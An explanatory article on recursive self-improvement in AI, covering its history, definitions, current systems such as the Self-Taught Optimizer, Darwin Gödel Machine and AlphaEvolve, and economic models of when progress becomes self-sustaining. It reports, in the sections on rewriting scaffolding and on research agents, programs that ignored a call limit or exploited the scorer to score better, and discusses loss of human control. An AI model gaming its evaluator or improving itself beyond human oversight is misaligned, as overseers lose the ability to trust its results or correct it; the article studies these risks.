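# AI Systems That Improve AI: Whether Self-Improvement Is a Threshold for Risk, and How Early It Would Be Recognised

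## What it means for AI to improve AI

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became practical in the 2020s, when companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI began using their own language models to write code, prepare training data and run experiments for later models. Many researchers and campaigners hold that danger rises sharply once AI systems train themselves or build their successors. Others expect risk to grow gradually with what the systems can do, whether people or AI systems build them. Judging between these views requires knowing what work goes into a model and how much of it a model can already do.

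### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train such a model. They first collect, clean and filter enormous amounts of text and other data. In pre-training, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. With text, the model mostly has to predict how a passage continues. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly.

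Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers fine-tune it on selected examples of good work. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward or a penalty according to the outcome. People can judge the outcome, and so can a machine if the answer is easy to check, as with a mathematics problem or a program that must pass its tests. Developers alternate between this training and evaluation until the model meets their specification. They then turn the model into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps.

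Much of AI research, meaning all the work of building AI systems, goes into finding out how the next model should differ from the last. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between the two main jobs at leading AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. The report also ranks the tasks by how hard they seem to automate, from engineering as the easiest, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting a research direction as the hardest.

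AI already does the more basic work of improving AI. Models filter training data and grade other models' answers at a scale no human staff could match. They also help make reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with a built-in way of scoring success. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout. An expert provides the documents, the spreadsheets and the criteria for a good result, and an agent practises on them. One employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that internal AI tools had let him generate around a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made himself. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) relays an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models,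 with AI systems running experiments that people direct.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay on the company's own practice, reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue. How much those gaps matter depends on how much of the difficulty of research lies in choosing problems. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* treats near-term automation as plausible on the assumption that a great deal of AI research reduces to software engineering. If that is right, little of the work is left for people, but if choosing the problem is most of the difficulty, AI has taken over the laborious part and people still do the important part. In either case, a long training run still occupies chips, whether a person or an AI designed it.

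### Good's argument and the later term

The argument that such a process could become self-reinforcing comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion which left human intelligence far behind. Today the term "intelligence explosion" means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Good was already concerned about control, and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile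 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first half of the argument is nearly true by definition, because a machine that surpasses everyone at everything also surpasses them at designing machines. The explosion is harder to establish because it requires the step to repeat, with the second machine building a third and the third a fourth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that this iteration is only implicit in Good's text. Good gave no reason why each step should be as large or as quick as the one before. If each improvement were much harder than the last, the series could go on for ever and still produce little improvement in total.

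Good also expected that, until someone built the ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers in very close partnership, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. This resembles the present more than his intelligence explosion does. He thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, which counts against him as a forecaster but doesn't affect his argument, because it is conditional on the machine being built. He considered a case from science fiction in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and answered that it could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) argues that this kind of reluctance makes self-improvement substantially less likely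 than most accounts assume.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) came later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007, where it meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on a task. Current usage has drifted far from this demanding definition, becoming both broader and narrower. Ord applies the term to everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, including loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that by November 2026 OpenAI was publishing on the subject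 without spelling out the abbreviation.

Two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun there, because they define RSI differently. As Ord uses the term, it began years ago.

The technical literature has the same problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and separated bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which it also changes the standard or the process of improvement. Nearly all the papers were about bounded self-refinement, typically with automatic scoring and a person who audits the outcome. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robotics, reserves the term RSI for cases where a change also alters the process that makes the changes, and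 finds few such cases, but its diagram applies the label "RSI" to the ordinary loop, in which that process stays the same.

Researchers can test for the demanding kind of self-improvement. If an agent builds a better agent, which then builds something better still, the newer agent may be the better builder, or it may only have started from a better system. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving both agents the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing what they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They examined 114 studies, of which 90 described their own systems as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Twenty-six claimed a better procedure for making improvements, but only four of those had compared the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points on a matched budget. This is a reason to treat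 the RSI label with care, although the finding covers only published papers, and the most advanced work happens inside companies that choose what to release.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has tried to separate recursive self-improvement (RSI) from routine AI development for policy purposes. Under the definition on its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page, an AI system must improve its own architecture, training process or code in a way that makes it meaningfully more capable, and the improved version must then make further improvements. An agent that speeds up one training run meets half of this definition at most. The institute expects gains to compound across models, tools and the software that coordinates groups of agents, rather than come from a single breakthrough, and it sees RSI already emerging inside frontier companies. Jackson, in *Drawing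 the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The definition is sensible, but it makes early warning difficult because only the second round of improvement shows that the first was more than routine.

### Four stages of handing over the work

Changing an AI system involves setting a goal, doing the work, judging the result and deciding whether to adopt it. People can hand each of these steps to AI separately, so it is more useful to ask who does each one than to rely on the term "self-improvement".

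| Stage | Who sets the goal | Who does the work | Who judges the result | Who decides on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | People | People, with AI supplying pieces on request | People | People |
| Assistant | People | Mostly AI | People, with automatic tests | People |
| Supervised project leader | People choose the problem, AI chooses the steps | AI | AI along the way, people at the end | People |
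| Sole builder of the successor | AI, perhaps within a purpose that people once gave it | AI | AI | AI |

In the first three rows, improvement is still human-directed. The last row is autonomous improvement, in which AI proposes, carries out, evaluates and adopts changes to itself or its successor with no people involved in those steps.

Anthropic's history of its own work illustrates these stages. Between 2023 and 2025 its staff used AI as a tool, asking chatbots for short pieces of code and pasting the answers into their editors. Claude served as an assistant when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave it access to the computers and little more than some pasted text, and in about two hours it isolated the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days. Claude's role was closer to project leader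 in an April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the question and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude-powered agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so some judgments were still left to people. Anthropic gives no date for the final stage.

A company's uses of AI rarely all fit in one row. The company may let agents lead small studies of training methods but use them as tools when planning its largest training run, and "AI builds our AI" could describe either.

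An old objection to this subject is that software has always helped to build its successors. Programmers use one version of a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, to produce the next. Engineers design new chips with software that runs on the old ones. Toner and colleagues report that some observers consider AI tools in human-driven research equally mundane, comparable to using modern programming languages instead of machine code.

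The objection is right that products ordinarily help to make their successors. Chip-design programs even belong in the assistant row, since they do much of the detailed layout and score it against set targets. But compilers and chip-design programs have not moved down the table. After decades of better compilers, people still decide what the next one should do and whether to release it. Language models went from supplying snippets to leading small projects in about three years, and Toner and colleagues found that each new generation takes on tasks that previously needed a person. A self-improving system therefore differs from a first-generation tool in how much more of the job its next version can take over. By this measure, a model that always remained an assistant would be in the same category as a compiler. The difference is one of degree, at least until the last row.

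The word "self" is also ambiguous. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what it refers to. It could be the model's weights, the agent with its scaffolding and memory, or the whole laboratory with its staff, agents, automatic graders and data centres. A successor is often a new model from a fresh training run, so strictly speaking nothing has improved itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the widest reading, in which recursive improvement need not involve one AI rewriting itself, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It adds that more AI participation alone does not show that this is happening.

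Whether an AI system counts as improving itself depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Salvaggio argues that something has to generate the signal by which a change counts as better, and that for now a model cannot supply equally good signals for every part of its own design. If the system includes the whole laboratory, the signal comes from inside it, because the people who provide it work there. Laboratories have always improved themselves in this sense. If the system is only the model, the judgement comes from outside, which puts the model in one of the upper rows. Anyone who claims that AI is improving itself should say which boundary they mean.

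### Three things people mean by a threshold

Talk of RSI as a threshold runs together three different things, and they need not happen at the same time.

One is the point at which progress sustains itself. Below it, AI help makes research faster but the gains from each round shrink, so the process settles down unless people add more staff or computing power. Above it, each round yields enough to bring on the next at least as quickly. Similar equations govern nuclear chain reactions. RSI in Ord's broad sense can go on indefinitely below this point. Crossing it also does not require the last row of the table. Anthropic describes a possible future in which efficiency gains keep compounding while people still set research directions and judge results.

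A separate question is whether people keep effective control, meaning that they can still understand what the systems are doing, correct them and stop them. Toner and colleagues give two reasons why automation threatens this control. People see less of the research process, and faster progress gives them less time to react. Only the second reason depends on speed, so a company that handed code review and evaluation to AI because it was cheaper could lose control even if progress did not speed up. Scribner argues that the RSI threshold is not a danger by itself, and that researchers fear its combination with a lack of human control and rogue agents. People could also lose control without any self-improvement. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* grants that people might create dangerous superintelligent AI without help from AI, although most accounts of catastrophe treat self-improvement as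 a substantial contributing factor.

In the remaining sense, a threshold is a condition in a law or a company's safety policy that triggers a duty. Ord lists possible forms for such restrictions, including a limit on how much capability may increase per month, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on particular approaches. Rule-makers can set this threshold anywhere, and would like to set it before the other two points. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that there is still no agreement on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

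Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "When AI begins to build itself", proposes five levels of AI involvement in AI research, with a rule for each. Ordinary research help needs no extra restriction. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal requires isolation and logs. A system that forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure faces limits on resources and compulsory outside testing. A system that carries out most of the research process needs a special licence and continuous audit. Full recursive self-improvement without supervision is forbidden in principle. The licence rule would be hard to apply because someone must establish that AI does "most" of a company's research, and a system can produce most of the code and text long before it does most of the thinking.

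## How present systems train and modify themselves

People say that an AI system "trains itself" when it learns from its own attempts at a task, rewrites the code around it, speeds up the training of its successor, or carries out a research project on AI. All four happen today, but they differ in what they change, what checks they rely on, and how much one round of improvement helps with the next.

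### Learning from their own attempts

The oldest method, self-play, comes from games. A program plays against a copy of itself, and training adjusts its weights to make winning moves more likely. The opponent gets stronger along with the learner, so the games stay hard enough for it to keep improving. By the end of 2017, Google's DeepMind had reached superhuman strength in Go and chess this way without showing its programs any human games. Once the process is running, nobody has to supply an opponent or a score. But the program improves only at playing that game. A program that has mastered Go is no better at designing Go programs than when it started, and the training method, which people wrote, stays the same.

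Developers of language models turned to mathematics and programming because a machine can check answers in those fields by fixed rules, which it can't do for an essay. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach widely known in January 2025 with its model R1. To train an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a base model problems with known answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, a simple program scored them, and training made the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. This training used no worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek reported that the model's first-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

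To build the released version of R1, DeepSeek had a partly trained version write new solutions to a set of problems, kept about 600,000 that passed a check, and used them to retrain the original base model. People had still collected the problems, though, and a fixed collection becomes less useful as the model improves. The model learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or never solves, because every solution gets the same mark and none is above average.

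One remedy is to let the model write the problems. Researchers had tried this with programming exercises by 2023, as Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) note in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. In Absolute Zero, which a group led from Tsinghua University published in May 2025, one model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the true output. As solver, it sees only some of these pieces and has to work out the missing one. The proposer gets the most reward for problems that the solver rarely gets right, and none for problems that it always or never solves, which keeps the problems slightly ahead of the model's ability. This comes close to self-play for language models, but a computer still checks the answers by running the programs, and people chose short programs as the practice material.

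Companies also use models to generate training data for later models. At the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" of this kind, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. How far this can go depends on how many subjects have results that can be checked quickly and reliably, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the key question about data in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They expect AI research to be one of these subjects, since an agent can change some code, run it and see whether training got faster, whereas biology may have to wait for slow and noisy experiments. That seems right for the engineering side of AI research, but it is less clear for the choice of research direction, where it may take a year and a large training run to find out whether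 the choice was good.

### Rewriting the code around a fixed model

Retraining a model is expensive, but its scaffolding is ordinary code, and a model that can program can edit it. Zelikman and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. They started from a short program, the improver, which takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks the model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. Then they gave the improver its own code to work on. A new improver counted as better if it found better solutions, on average, to a set of practice problems. In symbols,

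Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L),

where Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, û is the average score that an improver achieves on the practice problems, and L is the language model. The improver appears twice on the right because it is both the tool and the material.

GPT-4 devised several sound search strategies, including keeping a list of the best attempts so far and building on those. Some resembled scaffolding that researchers proposed only after the model's training data ended. The average score on the practice problem rose over the first three rounds, and one improved version of the improver also beat the original on five kinds of problem it had never worked on. A model has to be good enough at programming before it can gain anything by rewriting its own tools, and weaker models got worse results as the process continued. GPT-3.5 sometimes had sensible ideas but implemented them badly. Its average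 score fell from round to round, and only three of its 25 runs gained as much as 3%.

The scoring function is the only check on the rewritten code, and it has flaws. In an early version, some rewritten code returned its predictions in a format the researchers hadn't expected, and the function reported an accuracy of more than 1,000%. When the researchers did not strictly enforce the limit on calls to the model, programs that ignored the limit scored better, so the improver selected them. Zelikman and colleagues also say that the method is not full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 never changes.

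*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious system. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, such proofs are impossible to find for most changes, so the newer system uses a test instead. It starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads records of its test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it takes a programming test and joins the archive.

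After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. The changes let it view part of a file instead of the whole, replace a single passage of text, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one. Twice in the best agent's line of descent, a change lowered the score before later changes raised it above all earlier scores. Because weak agents can lead to better ones, the archive keeps agents that a simpler search would discard.

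| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Logic puzzles (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Dividing a network (Maxcut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | String grid distance | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Quadratic assignment | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
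| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot (several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Zhang and colleagues assume that a better agent is also better at improving agents, because self-modification is itself a coding task. Their one piece of evidence is a comparison run in which the original agent did all the modifying and only the agents it produced changed. That run improved at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is better evidence than most of the literature offers, but it falls short of the swap test described earlier. That test needs identical starting points, and the two runs soon had different agents to work on.

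Part of the gain from better scaffolding evidently carries over to other models, including newer ones, but a model's weights limit what any scaffolding can draw out of it. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the first agent and 59.5% in the best evolved agent. With o3-mini, the same evolved agent solved 33%. The process was also slow. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best evolved agent still trailed the best private agents that companies had built by hand, though nobody knows whether a longer run would have caught up with them.

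The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept its benchmark fixed, along with its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Other researchers have since loosened the rules. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rebuilds its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), even the procedure for making modifications can change in Hyperagents and Gödel Agent. These designs address the objection that people wrote the method of improvement, but they still need outside evidence that a change was an improvement.

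### Speeding up the training of a successor

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, works on the infrastructure that trains and runs Google's models (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each version. Two of Google's Gemini models then propose edits. The smaller one produces many suggestions, and the larger one occasionally produces better ones. The evaluator runs each new version, and the system stores the results and gives the better programs back to the models as a basis for further edits.

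AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large tables of numbers. The chip has to cut each table into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the table and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to pick the size, using half of the shapes that Google's engineers had used in real work. The other half served as the test. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues say that the work took days instead of the several months engineers would have needed, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineers' time at weeks.

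Making the kernel 23% faster shortened the training run by only 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the run. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. Another rule that AlphaEvolve found, for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power, which would otherwise sit idle. At Google's scale that's worth a great deal of money, but it would take about a hundred more improvements of that size to double what the company gets out of its machines. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips, though software used later in the design process would have found the same change.

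By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing those chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, but reported that the payments company Klarna had used the tool to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Gemini's gain may have been only 1% because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from their own system.

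Work on kernels at other companies shows the same thing more precisely. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's agent produced kernels up to 17 times faster than standard ones and cut development from weeks to hours. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), agents made three kernels for a new AI chip about nine times faster on average. The originals needed between 4.6 and 21.3 times the minimum number of cycles the hardware allows, and the final versions needed between 1.11 and 1.25 times the minimum. Even a better agent could make these kernels at most 25% faster on that chip. Larger gains would require changing the chip, or changing the model so that it needs different kernels.

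This is a closed loop in the literal sense, because Gemini models helped speed up the training of later Gemini models, and AlphaEvolve does better when it runs on a stronger model. But shortening a training run by 1% doesn't by itself produce a more capable model. People have to use the time saved, for example on a larger run or more experiments. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each turn of the loop takes months. As a future step, they suggest training the next models directly on AlphaEvolve's best work, which would make the link much tighter.

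People also do more than tell the system what to achieve and leave it to work out how. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only by seeing what AlphaEvolve did with their first request. A faster kernel is an easier goal to specify because speed is simple to measure. For a goal like "a better model", writing the evaluator may be most of the work.

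### Carrying out whole research projects

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which comes closer than any other published system to being a full AI researcher, one that finds its own questions. Given a broad topic within machine learning, it proposes ideas and searches the literature to discard any that resemble existing work. It then writes code and runs experiments in four stages: a first investigation, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of which components matter. At each stage it tries several branches and continues from the best one. Finally, it writes a paper section by section, and an automated reviewer scores it.

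Researchers submitted three papers written by an AI system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the researchers then withdrew it as planned. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop devoted to ideas that had not worked. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

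People filtered the most promising output at each stage and picked the final three papers for their fit with the topic, working code and correct formatting, but they did not edit the ideas, code or text. Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the same papers would have appeared anyway, among many others and at greater cost. That is a fair point about authorship, but the filtering matters more when judging how well the system can run a research programme, because deciding which results deserve attention is a large part of a scientist's job. The success rate of one in three applies only to papers that people had already selected.

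The automated reviewer was supposed to take over some of this judgement. On papers from 2025, too recent to have been in its training data, its accuracy was 66% with accepted and rejected papers weighted equally, about the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier study. But it erred more often by accepting weak papers, while the human reviewers erred more often by rejecting good ones. It accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. This leniency does little harm if people read the papers afterwards, but in a loop without people it would let a good deal of weak work through to the next round.

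The automated reviewer scored the AI Scientist's papers higher with each generation of the language model inside it. Those models came from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which used none of the AI Scientist's discoveries to build them. The system's weaknesses also included naive ideas, faulty implementations and invented citations. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept, which seems about right. Models have improved a great deal since the 2025 workshop.

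Anthropic's experiment of April 2026, mentioned earlier as an example of AI leading a project, gave its agents a narrower problem that mattered more to AI companies, known as weak-to-strong supervision. If people one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, they will need training methods that work even when the supervisor knows less than the system being trained. Researchers study this by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They train a stronger model on the weak model's partly wrong answers, and judge the method by how close the result comes to the same model trained on correct answers.

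This gives the agents a single number to raise, as AlphaEvolve has when it works on a kernel, even though the research question has no known solution. Chan and colleagues count a safety research problem among the cases in which AI systems, working on their own, have beaten human experts. People still set the question and the rubric, though, and the result transferred poorly to production-scale models. The agents improved what the score measured, but part of that improvement was specific to the test, which is a milder form of the weakness seen in the 1,000% accuracy.

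This experiment was about supervising stronger models, and a company could use a method for doing that to train its next system. That system could then run the next study. At present, people decide whether a result is good enough to adopt before it is used in training.

### Which of these close the loop

A loop is closed if the changed system makes the next round of changes, and makes them better because it was changed. The four processes meet this condition to very different degrees.

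| Process | What changes | What stays fixed | What the next round gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from its own attempts | The model's weights | The training method and the check | A stronger learner, on tasks that have a check |
| Rewriting its scaffolding | The code around the model | The weights and the benchmark | A better editor of code, up to the model's limits |
| Speeding up training | Kernels, scheduling rules, circuits | The goal and the evaluator | Slightly cheaper training, some months later |
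| Whole research projects | Published or internal knowledge | The agent that did the work | Nothing, until people adopt the result |

So far, the systems that most fully feed their improvements back into themselves have changed the least. Self-play has done this completely since 2017 without runaway growth in general ability, because it improves only skill at a game. Systems that rewrite their own scaffolding also build on their own improvements, but the underlying model stays fixed. AlphaEvolve contributes to the training of the model itself, but in small steps, and people decide which changes to install. The AI Scientist covers the widest range of work but does not feed its results back into itself.

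The worrying case would combine the two, with an agent that tests and adopts changes as freely as the Darwin Gödel Machine does but applies them to the training of its own model. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as a future direction, an agent that rewrites its own training script and produces a new model to run on. They did not attempt it because training such models takes so much computing power and would have added considerable complexity. A frontier company has the computing power, but it would still need a test of improvement that remains valid as the system gets better at passing it.

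## When improvement becomes self-sustaining

Even if each of a company's models built the next one entirely on its own, progress could still slow down. Each model would be a better researcher than the last, but the remaining improvements would be harder to find. Whether progress slows depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have long studied the same question for technology in general, and most of the mathematics comes from them.

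### Slow, exponential and faster growth

Let A stand for how good an AI system is at the work of improving AI. The simplest assumption is that the rate of progress depends only on A:

rate of progress = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how much a better system speeds up the work. If p is 0, a better system doesn't speed it up. If p is 1, a system that is twice as good makes progress twice as fast, and if p is greater than 1, more than twice as fast.

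The cases are easiest to compare by how long A takes to double. In each doubling, A rises by twice as much as in the one before and 2^p times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last.

| Exponent p | Shape of growth | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | Twice as long |
| 0.5 | Roughly the square of time | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | Exponential | The same |
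| 1.5 | Faster than exponential | 0.71 times as long |
| 2 | Faster than exponential | Half as long |

In the last row, if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years, when the curve becomes vertical. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the equation produces one whenever p is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some factor that the equation omits would limit growth first, and the useful prediction is the steep part of the curve before then.

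### The research model and the meaning of r

This equation doesn't explain where p comes from. Recent work mostly derives it from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Ord writes as

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for crowding. When twice as many researchers work at the same time, some duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating, so output less than doubles. With λ at 0.7, for example, it rises by 62%. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A now means, more exactly, how much work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing power.

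If the number of human researchers stays the same, A^(1−β) is the only term that changes. Its exponent is below 1, so each doubling of A takes longer than the last. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially only because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, has grown.

AI changes this because better software adds to the supply of researchers. If AI does all the research, labour equals the available computing power C multiplied by A. When each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. Putting C × A in place of L gives

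rate of progress = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, this reduces to the first equation, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds itself up when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is larger than β. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, with a threshold of r = 1.

This ratio, r, measures the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under full automation, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. The doubled effort eventually yields more than one further doubling of efficiency if r is above 1, so progress speeds up, and less than one if r is below 1.

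Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. This exponent and the ratio λ/β pass 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere, so confusing them gives the wrong speed. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write the exponent as 1 + β(r − 1), where r is the ratio. This form shows that r alone determines whether progress speeds up, while both r and β affect by how much. From here on, r always means λ/β.

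### A worked example

Suppose λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.4, and computing power is fixed. When A doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.7, or 1.62. The remaining factor, A^0.5, multiplies it by another 1.41, making progress 2.30 times as fast overall. Each doubling requires twice as large an increase in A as the one before, so it takes 2/2.30, or 0.87, times as long, a reduction of about 13%.

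If crowding is worse, with λ = 0.4 and β still 0.5, r is 0.8. Doubling A then makes progress only 1.87 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 2/1.87 times as long, or about 7% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year in every case.

| | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 12.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 22.4 months |
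| First three doublings together | 2.6 years | 3 years | 3.2 years |
| First ten (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 13.9 years |
| First twenty (about a million-fold) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 41.8 years |

After three doublings the fast case is only about seven months ahead of the slow one, a gap that a delayed product launch could hide. After twenty doublings the gap is almost 35 years. Progress never stops in the slow case, and AI still does all the research, but in the fast case the curve would become vertical after 7.7 years.

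Although r = 1 is a sharp dividing line in the equations, crossing it by a small margin changes very little for a long time, and nobody working in a laboratory would notice the day it happened. With λ = 0.51 and β = 0.5, r is 1.02 and progress speeds itself up, but each doubling takes only 0.7% less time than the last. The progress curve would take about 145 years to become vertical.

Real improvements also arrive in separate steps and at irregular times. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with individual improvements that arrive at random, more often as A rises. The dividing line stayed at r = 1, but the singularity now had a range of possible dates instead of one. In one illustration, each improvement doubled A, and the average time to the singularity was 19 months. Even with every parameter known exactly, there was a 90% chance that it would take between about 10 and 32 months.

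The examples so far assume that AI does all the research, which is not the case today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in a form that also applies when people do some of the work. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in software efficiency raises the rate of progress by more than 1% (an elasticity above 1), with the number of people and chips unchanged. In the fast example above, the increase is 1.2%, of which 0.5% comes from building on earlier ideas and 0.7% from the larger AI workforce. When people still do part of the work, the workforce contribution depends on how much better AI raises the whole team's output. Meeting the condition is therefore different from full automation, and in the slow example AI does all the research without the condition being met. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues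 roughly calculated that the feedback was still too weak to meet the condition, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

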